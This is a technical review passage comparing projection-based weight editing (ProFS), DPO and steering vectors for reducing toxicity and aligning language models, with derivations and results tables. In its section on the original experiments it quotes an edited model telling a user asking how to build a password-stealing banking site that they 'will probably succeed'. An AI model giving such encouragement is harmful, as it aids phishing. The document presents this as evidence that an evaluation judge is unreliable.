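To compare the edit with DPO, Uppaal and colleagues replace the transformer with one matrix W followed directly by the softmax. If x represents the text so far and w_y is the output embedding of token y (its row in the unembedding matrix), the model's probability for y is

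π(y|x) = exp(w_yᵀWx) / Z(x)

Differentiating the logarithm gives

∇log π(y|x) = (w_y − w̄(x))xᵀ

Here w̄(x), which comes from the normalizer Z(x), is the average output embedding of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The difference r = w_y − w̄(x) is the answer token's embedding minus this average.

At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half. Let y⁺ be the toxic token and y⁻ the preferred, non-toxic one. The gradient of the DPO loss is then

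∇L = (β/2N) Σ [r⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − r⁻(x⁻)ᵀ]

and training moves W in the opposite direction. The published version differs from this in three ways. It has β instead of β/2, which only changes the size of the step. It puts the toxic answer in the place of the preferred one, which reverses the sign and would train the model to be more toxic. It also has w_y where r should be, on the grounds that the normalizers cancel between the two answers.

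The normalizers cancel if both answers follow the same text, because then x⁺ = x⁻. But the gradient for the pair is then (w_{y⁺} − w_{y⁻})xᵀ, which contains no difference between toxic and non-toxic embeddings for DPO to learn. That difference appears only after the two answers diverge, when the normalizers no longer cancel.

Fortunately the main conclusion survives the correction. Putting the factor model into the right formula gives, for each pair,

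(a⁺r⁺ − a⁻r⁻)μᵀ + r⁺(Bf)ᵀ + (r⁺ − r⁻)(B̃f̃)ᵀ + noise

Only the term r⁺(Bf)ᵀ contains the toxic subspace, so the first step of DPO subtracts some toxic information from W, mixed with terms for common words, context and noise. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise, but slowly. ProFS instead estimates the subspace with an SVD and removes it completely, which is why it is described as a denoised DPO step.

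A more serious problem is that B is on the wrong side of W. In the gradient, Bf multiplies W from the right, so it describes which inputs the step responds to. Removing that information would require W(I − P), but ProFS computes (I − P)W, which changes what the matrix can output. In GPT-2 medium, W_d(I − P) isn't even defined, because the input to W_d has 4,096 entries and P is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix.

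A better argument uses the other factor, r⁺, which does describe outputs. When the toxic answer contains an insult, r⁺ points from the average word towards that insult, so a DPO step reduces the layer's output in the direction of insulting words. The directions v₁ and v₂ favour the same kinds of words. It is therefore plausible that the two methods suppress similar outputs, but this argument no longer depends on the factor model.

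Even when the DPO step and the projection suppress the same directions, they suppress them by different amounts. The DPO step shifts the output for a new input x in proportion to x's similarity to the training inputs, whether or not the output had a toxic component, whereas the projection removes exactly the toxic component present. The DPO shift also grows with β and the learning rate, which have no equivalent in the projection.

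### Flipped labels and the missing sign

Uppaal and colleagues found that ProFS is almost immune to labelling errors. The same errors can cancel out a difference-of-means steering vector. If two pairs both have the difference (0, 2, 0), but someone has swapped the labels of the second, the rows of T are (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0). Their average is zero, so a steering vector computed from that average would do nothing.

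The SVD's directions come from TᵀT, the sum of each row's outer product with itself. Reversing a row's sign leaves its outer product unchanged, so TᵀT is the same with or without the swap. It has an 8 in the middle of its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so v₁ = (0, 1, 0) in both cases and the edit is the same.

More generally, if t̄ is the mean of the rows and C their covariance,

TᵀT/N = t̄t̄ᵀ + C

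Flipping a random fraction p of the labels multiplies t̄ by about 1 − 2p. The first term shrinks, and C grows by the same amount. The first DPO gradient is also an average over pairs, and flipping a pair reverses the sign of its contribution, so the useful part of the gradient is also multiplied by about 1 − 2p.

On GPT-2 with 500 pairs, the measured toxicity was:

| Labels flipped | DPO | ProFS |
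|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

Flipping 10% of the labels should shrink the first DPO gradient by a fifth, but it cost DPO about 43% of its reduction in toxicity. The first step alone evidently doesn't account for how DPO responds to noise. (The edit isn't perfectly immune either, since μ comes from the sentences labelled non-toxic. The toxic and non-toxic means are almost parallel in GPT-2, so this matters little.)

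The drawback of this immunity is that if someone swapped every label to make the model more toxic, ProFS would compute practically the same edit and make it less toxic. The method uses the difference between the sentences in a pair but ignores which of them people prefer. It improves the model only because, in the factor model, toxic sentences contain something that the others lack.

ProFS can stand in for preference training when the preference is for less of something, but not when it is a choice between two alternatives, as many preferences are. Suppose that American spelling corresponds to +1 along some direction and British spelling to −1. A projection sets both to zero, whichever the developer wanted, while DPO or a steering vector could push the model toward either spelling.

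### When the difference of means is the best vector

A steering vector computed as a difference of means uses the same differences as ProFS but keeps their sign. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove for pairs of answers the result that Mazzawi and colleagues use for prompts: the mean difference is the constant vector with the smallest squared error. Let h₊ and h₋ be the activations for an answer with the desired trait and one without it. The difference of means is then the v that minimizes

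E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The objective is convex, and its derivative, 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], is zero only at that v.

The theorem assumes only that the means are finite, but it concerns only the distance between activations. A vector can do well by this measure and still miss the directions that later layers respond to.

Im and Li compared the difference-of-means vector with three alternatives on Llama 2 7B, an open chat model from 2023, using seven behaviours such as refusal and wealth-seeking. It had the highest accuracy on multiple-choice questions for all seven behaviours, but came first for only four when the model wrote free-form answers. For the other three, a steering vector made from a trained classifier's weights did better. On willingness to accept correction, that vector moved the score by 7.6 points on a ten-point scale, while the difference of means moved it by 2.3.

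On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer, the difference of means also lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. The objective is only to find a vector that moves wrong answers towards right ones, and it does not cover inputs the model already answers correctly. A projection is safer in this respect because it does not change an output that has no component in the chosen subspace.

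Im and Li also show that when a classifier's weights start at zero, its first gradient step is exactly along the difference of means. As in DPO, the first step follows a plain signed average, and later steps depart from it.

Two of their alternatives used principal component analysis (PCA), which is closely related to the SVD, and did badly. This doesn't count against ProFS, because PCA first subtracts the mean difference and so works from C alone, whereas the SVD in ProFS works from t̄t̄ᵀ + C. If all the differences are identical, C is zero and PCA finds no direction, but the SVD returns their common direction. ProFS also has a centring step, but it removes μ, the mean of the non-toxic vectors, rather than the mean difference.

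### The original experiments

Uppaal and colleagues measured toxicity by giving each model 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke offensive text and scoring the continuations with a classifier called Detoxify. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary language. For GPT-2 medium the results were:

| Model | Pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
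| Unmodified | none | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4% | 29.9 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without centring | 500 | 9.9% | 94.9 |

The last row shows that a low toxicity score can be misleading. Without centring, the edit removes the direction for common words, so the model writes nonsense, which the classifier rates as harmless.

The same concern applies, much more mildly, to the comparison between DPO and ProFS. DPO left perplexity almost unchanged, while ProFS raised it by 9%. With a smaller β, DPO might have lost some fluency but reduced toxicity further, but the experiments used only β = 0.1. They show that ProFS is effective and fast (it took 16 seconds, against 187 for DPO on the same 500 pairs), but not that it reduces toxicity more than DPO for the same loss of fluency.

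The steering method Toxification Reversal did about as well as the edit, getting down to 27.9%. It finds toxic directions in the attention heads on each run and steers away from them. DExperts, which adjusts the output probabilities with two extra models, got down to 13.9%, but its text was noticeably less fluent.

Uppaal and colleagues also tested a broader preference, for helpful and harmless answers. They applied both methods to Mistral 7B with 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a data set in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. GPT-4o mini then compared the new answers with those of the unmodified model, and chose the ProFS answers 78.2% of the time and the DPO answers 74.1% of the time.

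That is a surprisingly good result for a method that ignores which answer people prefer, but a four-point gap with so little training data is weak evidence that ProFS is better. The judge may also be unreliable. In a related test on harmful requests, a user asked how to build a fake banking site to steal passwords. The edited model's answer included "You can't, but you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed", and the judge preferred it to the original answer, which also refused and then explained encryption.

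### How much of the DPO gradient lies in the toxic subspace

Since the derivation is shaky, a direct measurement is more informative. Uppaal and colleagues computed G, the first DPO gradient for W_d at each layer of GPT-2, and then the ratio

‖PG‖_F / ‖G‖_F

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is 1 if the whole gradient changes outputs within the toxic subspace and 0 if none of it does. For a random matrix with k = 2 and D = 1,024 it would be about √(2/1,024), or 0.04.

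The measured ratios were well above those for random matrices. They were higher in later layers and rose as the number of pairs increased from 8 to 32 to 128. Both trends fit the theory, since the toy model has nothing between W and the softmax and so should describe the last layers best. More pairs should also average out more of the noise.

P multiplies G from the left, so this measurement concerns outputs and supports the repaired argument about insulting words, not the published one about B. A random matrix is a weak baseline, because the real gradient consists largely of word embeddings, many of them for insults. A subspace for some other trait would have been a harder test. The ratio involves square roots, so a value of 0.5 would mean that only a quarter of the gradient's squared size lies in the subspace.

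The measurement covers one DPO step, but a full run takes many, and the gradient changes as the model does. Uppaal and colleagues compared finished models by how each layer changes the probabilities of particular tokens. Full DPO and ProFS both made toxic tokens less likely and common ones more likely, and in both, the layers' combined effect was close to the sum of their individual effects. The effects of ProFS were more concentrated in the later layers than those of DPO.

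Other work on models trained with DPO shows that the change is spread across many neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) took the original model and set the activations of the neurons with the most toxic output vectors to their post-DPO values. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. The result rules out the explanation that DPO works through a few toxic neurons, but it is compatible with a toxic subspace, to which thousands of neurons can each contribute a little.

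### Later tests, and whether toxicity is a special case

*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. It accepts that toxicity lies in a subspace but disputes that each layer has its own. In a small Qwen3 model, the top direction from the ProFS procedure favoured toxic words in several middle layers, but in the first and last layers it favoured words like "message" and "Conference". The error bound predicts this kind of failure, because σ_k is small where a layer barely represents toxicity, and noise then dominates.

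Their own method, GLOSS, collects candidate directions from all layers, keeps those that match a list of bad words, and removes one shared subspace from many layers. The table gives toxicity on the English prompts used for GPT-2, with perplexity in brackets. DPO used 2,000 pairs, and the two edits used 500.

| Model | Unmodified | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% (10.6) | 39.2% (11.3) | 31.7% (12.5) | 25.3% (11.4) |
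| Qwen3-14B | 46.9% (9.7) | 29.2% (9.9) | 22.7% (10.8) | 21.4% (10.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% (9.7) | 27.5% (10.7) | 29.6% (11.6) | 24.5% (11.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% (15.8) | 29.1% (15.2) | 23.1% (18.8) | 22.8% (17.4) |

ProFS beat DPO on three of the four models here, but on only two with a second, multilingual set of prompts. Its perplexity was higher than DPO's every time. The original advantage over DPO thus partly carries over to newer models, and so does the loss of fluency.

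Duan and colleagues also removed a random subspace of the same size, which did not change toxicity but still raised perplexity. This is good evidence that the subspace they found is related to toxicity. Their evidence that all layers share it is weaker. They multiplied a toxic direction from layer 20 by 100, added it to average activations in the first and last layers, and found toxic words among the top tokens. Since they read every layer through the same unembedding matrix, such a large addition would almost certainly produce toxic words whether or not the layers share the subspace.

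*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the subspace from gradients instead of embedding differences. For each toxic token the model generates, it takes the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the last hidden state, then applies an SVD to these gradients. When a linear map and a softmax produce the output, this gradient is w_y − w̄, the quantity r⁺ in the first DPO step. The method is arguably closer to a denoised DPO step than ProFS is.

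The method intervenes on activations, replacing the last hidden state h with h − βPh, where β is a strength setting unrelated to the β in DPO. Singh and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a weight edit, because replacing the unembedding matrix W₀ with W₀(I − βP) would give the same result, W₀(I − βP)h.

On Mistral 7B, this reduced toxicity from 50.4% to 31.4%, compared with 34.8% for ProFS, and combining the two reduced it to 29.7%. On GPT-2 medium it had almost no effect (54.3% to 53.9%), while ProFS reduced toxicity to 24.5%. If both methods estimated the same toxic subspace well, they would probably rank more similarly on the two models. However, they also act at different layers, which could explain some of the difference.

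All these successes concern toxicity, which may be an unusually easy target. A fairly small vocabulary marks much toxic text, and *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), an earlier version of the GLOSS work, describes the toxic subspace as low-dimensional. Independent tests of ProFS on other traits are scarce. Si, Li and colleagues reviewed 27 papers in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026). The only weight edit among them was ProFS, which the study left out of its experiments because it mainly targets toxic content.

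Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no comparable subspace for safety in a broader sense in five Llama and Qwen models. They used an SVD to extract the main directions of the weight change that turns a base model into a safety-trained one. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and removed those directions from the resulting update. This made the model less harmful, but it also hurt its mathematics performance more than removing random directions did. Keeping only the main directions amplified whatever the fine-tuning data taught, useful or harmful.

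Ponkshe and colleagues filtered fine-tuning updates rather than editing the model's existing weights, so their result isn't a direct test of ProFS. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping regions. In the factor model, there may be no separate B to remove for refusing dangerous requests, because the directions that carry this behavior also carry B̃f̃, the content the model needs for everything else.

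## The view that preference training amounts to a steering vector

A projection edit can only remove something, so ProFS can't replace preference training when people are choosing between two alternatives. Raina and colleagues argue more broadly that preference training with DPO changes a model in much the same way as adding one fixed vector to its hidden states, so it teaches the model "how to behave, not what to believe". Their measurements on LLaMA-2-7B show a large shared shift, but their derivation doesn't explain why the shift should be shared, and other experiments suggest that a fixed vector reproduces only part of DPO's effect.

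### From the preference loss to a direction

Take a prompt x whose preferred and rejected answers differ in the very next token. Let h be the final hidden state, after the last normalization, and let e_w and e_l be the output embeddings of the preferred and the rejected token. Each token's score is the dot product of its output embedding with h. The softmax normalizer is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

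log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = (e_w − e_l)ᵀh

Write u for the difference e_w − e_l. DPO compares this gap with the same gap in the reference model, whose final hidden state is h_ref. The loss for the pair is therefore

L = −log σ(β uᵀ(h − h_ref))

and its gradient with respect to h is

∇L = −β σ(−β uᵀ(h − h_ref)) u

The coefficient of u is a negative scalar, so if one could train h directly, gradient descent would move it in the direction of u at every step. The result would always have the form h_ref + αu for some positive α, which is steering with the vector u. This result is cleaner than the comparison between DPO and ProFS, which held only for the first step.

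Raina and colleagues also say that the direction is approximately the same for every prompt. If so, DPO would find a single steering vector, and the weight changes would just store it.

### The shift on LLaMA-2-7B

To test this, they trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on OASST1 and Anthropic HH, two collections of conversations in which people compared alternative answers. For each held-out prompt, they measured how the final-layer hidden state shifted between the original and trained models, then averaged these shifts over all prompts.

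The cosine between an individual prompt's shift and the mean shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. The matrix of these shifts had a second singular value less than a tenth of the first. Subtracting the mean shift from the trained model's hidden states nearly restored the base model's behaviour.

These numbers are high, given that two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine close to zero. But a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 still leaves a component perpendicular to the mean that is 28% to 39% as long as the shift itself. If the shifts are about equally long, the second singular value can be as small as reported only if this component is spread over at least nine further directions. It could include many small adjustments that differ from prompt to prompt, and these could matter for behaviour.

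The training settings also favoured the theory. The value of β was 1, ten times the default in the original DPO experiments. A value this high keeps the trained model close to its reference, where a simple description of the change is most likely to work.

A bigger problem is that neither measurement can distinguish a steering vector from a rank-one weight change. Cosines don't depend on length. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the rank-one update shifted the input (1, 0) by (0, 1) and (3, 0) by (0, 3). Both shifts have a cosine of 1 with their mean, and the second singular value is zero, but one shift is three times as long as the other. Raina and colleagues write the shift as α(x)v*, where the strength α(x) may depend on the prompt. They contrast this with a general linear map of h, but a rank-one matrix is a linear map that produces shifts of exactly this form. Their evidence supports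 a shared direction, which is a weaker claim than a constant shift.

### Why the derivation doesn't predict a shared direction

The vector u is the difference between two particular tokens' embeddings, so it varies from pair to pair. Suppose that the preferred answer to one prompt begins with "Yes" and the rejected one with "No", and that the reverse is true for a second prompt. The second pair's u is then the negative of the first's. Adding a constant vector c to the final hidden state changes the two gaps by cᵀu and −cᵀu. The average loss over the two pairs is lowest when cᵀu = 0, where it equals log 2, the same as before training. So no fixed vector reduces the average loss, although a model can easily learn which answer each prompt calls for.

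In their one direct test of the gradient's direction, Raina and colleagues evaluated the gradient on a grid of points around a hidden state and found that the gradients all pointed in essentially the same direction. But for a given pair, the gradient is parallel to u at every point, so the test could not have failed. They also suggest that the embedding differences may cluster around a few attributes such as helpfulness. This is possible, but they measured the variation in the shifts, not in the embedding differences. They do not report how closely the mean shift matches any embedding difference, although their conclusion uses the same symbol for both.

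The derivation has a second gap, because DPO does not train h. It trains weights, and h changes as a consequence. Consider the last MLP's output matrix W_d, and let zᵢ be its input for training pair i. Ignoring the final normalization, the first gradient step shifts the hidden state for a new input z by

ΔW_d z = (ηβ/2) Σ uᵢ (zᵢᵀz)

As with any gradient step on a matrix, each training pair counts in proportion to its similarity to the new input. In the yes-or-no example, suppose that the two prompts have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that ηβ/2 = 1. One step then shifts the first hidden state by u and the second by −u, which is what the data call for. The matrix of shifts has rank one here even though no constant vector could do the job, so the small second singular value on its own says little about steering. (The cosines do rule out this particular case.)

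For weights in earlier layers, the error signal is u backpropagated through all the later layers, which transform it differently for each input. The formula for u also applies only to the first token where the two answers diverge, because the normalizers no longer cancel after that.

So the shared direction on LLaMA-2-7B is an empirical finding that still needs an explanation, and the sum above suggests one unrelated to preferences. If all the inputs are similar, the weights zᵢᵀz are nearly equal, so every new input gets nearly the same shift whatever the error signals are. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fairly uniform set of conversations might then produce equally high cosines.

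Two controls could settle this, but Raina and colleagues report neither. The first is to fine-tune the same base model on the preferred answers alone, with the usual next-token loss. The second is to fine-tune another copy with DPO after randomly swapping the labels. If the cosines stayed above 0.9 in both cases, the shared direction would be a by-product of fine-tuning, whereas a sharp fall would mean that it depends at least partly on what people prefer.

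### Low rank doesn't mean shallow

Even if one accepts all these measurements, the conclusion about behaviour and belief doesn't follow. The rank of a change is the number of directions in which it moves the hidden states, and that number doesn't show whether a belief has changed. ROME's rank-one edit to a single matrix makes a model complete prompts as if the Space Needle were in Paris. If language models have beliefs, this edit plausibly changes one. Conversely, a training run that taught a dozen unrelated formatting habits could produce a high-rank change without affecting any belief.

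The final layer also doesn't help distinguish a late adjustment to a few word scores from different reasoning in the middle layers, because any change in the model's output has to pass through it.

Subtracting a task vector from the weights restores the original model exactly, even if the fine-tuning taught it a new language, so being able to undo DPO by subtraction doesn't show that it is shallow either. A test of belief would have to check whether the model's answers stay consistent across rewordings, follow-up questions and tasks that depend on the belief indirectly. Raina and colleagues name this consistency as a goal for future training methods but did not measure it.

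### How much of the preference loss a vector can remove

A more demanding test is to add a fixed vector to a model and measure how far the preference loss falls. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *The Anatomy of Alignment* on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of prompts with rated answers. They used the SimPO loss, which is similar to DPO but has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers.

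They computed the vectors as differences of means over 1,000 pairs and added them at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. One version used the residual stream directly, and the other used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these directions.

They compared the vectors with a small trained adapter at the same layer. The adapter reads the current activation x and computes an amount for each dictionary direction,

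aᵢ = sign(sᵢ) max(|sᵢ| − τᵢ, 0), where s = W_a x + b_a

then adds the corresponding combination of directions to the residual stream. The threshold τᵢ sets small amounts to zero, so only about 95 of the 65,000 or so directions are active at a typical token. As long as the same directions stay active, the shift is a low-rank matrix times x plus a constant, much like LoRA combined with a steering vector.

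| Change to Gemma 2 2B | Preference loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.99 |
| Averaged vector, residual stream | 5.64 |
| Averaged vector, dictionary directions | 5.39 |
| Input-dependent adapter | 2.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.19 |

The better vector achieved a third of the reduction in loss from full fine-tuning, and the adapter achieved 92%. Even a third may overstate the vector's effect. The residual-stream vector gave a loss of 5.69 with a multiplier of 0.1 and 5.64 with a multiplier of 2. It would be odd for a vector to have most of its effect at 0.1 and almost no further effect at 2, so some of the initial drop may come from a difference in how the unmodified model was evaluated.

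Ferrao and colleagues conclude that a single vector lacks the capacity for general preferences, and they extend this conclusion to vectors trained by gradient descent. But they tested only averaged vectors, which can be much worse than trained ones; the gap was 44 percentage points on the same model in experiments by Xu and colleagues. The signal available for averaging was also very weak in Ferrao and colleagues' data, where a linear classifier at layer 12 distinguished preferred from rejected answers with only 54.75% accuracy. Their result is good evidence against replacing preference training with a difference of means, but how well the best possible vector would do on these data is unknown.

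A low preference loss also doesn't guarantee a good model. The adapter's loss was close to that of full fine-tuning, but its open-ended answers became much worse. On a standard benchmark that compares answers with a reference model's, its win rate was 0.98%, compared with 8.48% for the unmodified Gemma, and some of its text had no spaces between words. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the adapter reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning, but the win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20%.

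The adapter gives more relevant evidence than the rank of a shift on whether preference training is superficial, because it shows which directions reduce the loss. Ferrao and colleagues used another language model to sort the directions by topic. Disabling the adapter's changes to directions for style and formatting raised the 2B model's loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while disabling its changes to directions for subjects like honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. On these data, a model can satisfy most of the preference objective by changing how its answers look. It is less certain that full fine-tuning does the same, since it was not limited to a dictionary at one layer.

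### What DPO changes inside the model

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at how the weights produce the shift, using GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B trained with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Training hardly changed individual weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the neurons whose output promotes toxic words were still there.

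In GPT-2, the effect of preference training looked a lot like steering. For prompts that had previously led to toxic text, the residual stream at layer 19 shifted in a consistent direction, out of the region where toxic neurons become active. Many neurons across the earlier layers each contributed a little to this shift.

Llama 2 did not show this pattern. Its MLPs are gated, and DPO reduced the output of the toxic neurons through both the gate and the term it multiplies. Both depend on the input, so the change is harder to describe as a fixed vector. Nearly all current models have gated MLPs, so results from older, ungated models may make DPO look more like steering than it usually is.

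*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* found that the most toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. It also compared DPO with a fixed vector on four models. The researchers took the vector from a linear classifier for toxic text and subtracted it from the residual stream at the last layer. The last column gives the vector's reduction in toxicity as a share of DPO's.

| Model | Unmodified | Fixed vector | DPO | Share of DPO's reduction |
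|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 50% |

A fixed vector thus accounts for between half and nearly all of the reduction in toxicity, though perplexity was somewhat higher than with DPO on every model. This is much better than the result on UltraFeedback. Toxicity is one trait, and the preference always goes the same way, so nothing like the yes-or-no problem arises.

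DPO changed individual neurons in opposing ways. Between 52% and 58% of MLP neurons wrote less in the toxic direction after training, and the rest wrote more. The drop in toxicity is the net effect. When the researchers set only the neurons that wrote less to their post-DPO activations in each original model, toxicity fell below DPO's level on GPT-2 and Mistral but stayed slightly above it on the other two models.

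They then imitated DPO without using any information from a DPO-trained model. They chose a little over half of all neurons, based on how closely their outputs align with the toxic direction, and slightly weakened those pointing towards toxicity while strengthening those pointing away. This matched or beat DPO on toxicity in all four models, but somewhat worsened another measure of text quality. Scaling a neuron's activation has the same effect as scaling its column of W_d, so if the choice of neurons is fixed in advance, the method is a closed-form weight edit. The shift it produces depends on how active each neuron is, so it differs between inputs.

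The results above all concern toxicity. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) looks at helpfulness and harmlessness more broadly, using 80 preference pairs and Llama 3.2 1B. It uses activation patching, replacing the base model's hidden states at one layer with those of the tuned model and measuring how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows. The effect peaked at layer 8 of 16. In a further test at layer 9, the top four SVD components of the tuned model's activations gave a mean effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

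Chaudhury concludes that alignment is local and low-rank, which would support part of the steering view, but the support is weak. The tuned model was the publicly released Instruct version, which differs from the base model in much more than preference training. Chaudhury ran the SVD on the tuned activations themselves, so it doesn't show that the difference between the models has low rank. The small effect in the late layers is also odd. Replacing the base model's last-layer hidden states with the tuned model's should give almost exactly the tuned model's predictions. If that barely changes the gap, the tuned model's own preferences are not much stronger than the base model's, and the large effect in the middle layers may come from mixing the activations of two models.

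The location also doesn't match the other evidence. Raina and colleagues found the strongest concentration on one direction in layers 22 to 30 of 32. Both results could be right if a change that begins in the middle layers grows as later layers process it, but neither experiment tested this.

### Training a vector on the preference loss

One can also approach the question from the other side, by keeping the preference loss and allowing only a vector to change. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced this method as BiPO (Bi-directional Preference Optimization). Let π_v be the model with v added to the residual stream at one layer. BiPO minimizes

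−E[log σ(sβ log(π_sv(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)) − sβ log(π_sv(y_l|x)/π(y_l|x)))]

where s is +1 or −1 at random. With s = 1 this is the DPO loss, with the unsteered model as the reference. With s = −1, the same vector has to make the rejected answer more likely when an operator subtracts it.

The derivation by Raina and colleagues actually describes BiPO. Training starts from v = 0, and the sign s cancels in the first gradient. If v acts on the final hidden state and the answers in each pair differ in one token, that gradient is −β/2 times the average of the embedding differences u. A vector is limited to this average, whereas DPO on the weights can adjust to each input separately.

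Cao and colleagues designed BiPO to fix a weakness of averaged vectors. The usual method records activations while the model reads an answer chosen for it, but the model's own continuation may not match that answer. In one of their examples, they forced Llama 2 to choose to secretly keep a buried treasure, and it went on to recommend honesty even with the averaged "wealth-seeking" vector added. BiPO instead trains the vector using the probability of complete answers.

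On Llama 2 7B, the trained vectors changed personality traits over a wider range than averaged vectors did. For power-seeking, the mean score on a four-point scale was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. MMLU accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original for all four traits tested.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, found that BiPO does badly on a different task, which is to work a given concept into every answer. They blame the reference model. An answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very unlikely under the original model, so a loss that measures everything relative to that model may hold the vector back. Their alternative, RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), uses

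Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y_c|) log π_v(y_c|x) − (1/|y|) log π_v(y|x)

where y_c is the answer with the concept, y the ordinary answer, and |y| the number of tokens in y. The weight β⁺ is the amount by which the original model's log-probability for y exceeds that for y_c, or 1 if that is larger, so unlikely answers count for more. A second term, Δ⁻, swaps the roles of the two answers and removes any positive component of h along v instead of adding v. The loss is −E[log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻)]. RePS therefore trains one direction to work both as a steering vector and as a kind of projection.

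The scores in the table range from 0 to 2 and combine how well an answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Each Gemma 2 model has two columns for two different layers, each with its own set of concepts. LoRA had rank 4 and acted on four layers, while the vectors acted on one.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | | Gemma 2 9B | | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
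| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector, next-token loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |

When trained with the same loss, LoRA beat the vector on the 2B model, results were mixed on the 9B model, and the vector was clearly better on the larger ones. A vector can't be meaningfully more expressive here than LoRA in four layers, so it probably did better on the larger models because it is easier to train. Wu and colleagues say that a more thorough search over settings might improve LoRA. Prompting was still the best method on every model except the smallest.

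The choice of loss made a big difference. RePS vectors scored three to four times as high as BiPO vectors of the same form, and BiPO did worse than a plain difference of means in three of four cases. A poor result from a vector trained with one preference loss is therefore weak evidence of what vectors can do.

The task also suits vectors unusually well, since the model should mention the same concept whatever the prompt. These scores show that a vector can compete with LoRA when the desired change is roughly constant, but not whether it can do so on data like UltraFeedback, where good answers to different prompts may have little in common.

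### Whether differently trained vectors use the same parts of the model

Vectors produced by averaging, next-token training and preference training might work differently if they point in different directions. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested this for refusal. They used each method to obtain a vector at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, then traced how each vector's effect spread through the later layers.

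For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that reproduces most of the steering effect. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

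The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, so most of each vector's length seems to lie in directions that make little difference to refusal. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues could set at least 85% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. The entries that mattered overlapped across vectors more than chance would predict.

This is a problem for any argument that relies on cosines, including the one for DPO. Two vectors can point in quite different directions and have the same effect, so a low cosine is poor evidence that two methods differ. Two shifts can also have a high cosine mostly because they share components that later computation ignores, while the components that affect behaviour differ.

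The comparison covers only vectors and only one behaviour, refusal, so it doesn't show that DPO on the weights uses the same circuit. It also doesn't include a vector for an unrelated trait, so it is hard to tell how much of the overlap is specific to refusal and how much would occur with any vector added at that layer.

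## The view that the match is only local and depends on where the change is made

Adila and colleagues claim that steering can imitate fine-tuning when the changes are small and the intervention site is right. This claim is more modest than that of Raina and colleagues, but it applies to fine-tuning in general. Their method trains a small adapter that computes a shift based on the hidden state h, so good results don't show that a constant vector could replace fine-tuning.

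### Expanding the MLP to first order

The gated MLP computes W_d (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h). It helps to name the intermediate results:

g = W_g h

u = W_u h

z = φ(g) ⊙ u

The output is then W_d z. If g and u change by small amounts Δg and Δu, the product rule gives

Δz ≈ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ Δg + φ(g) ⊙ Δu

up to terms that shrink with the square of the change.

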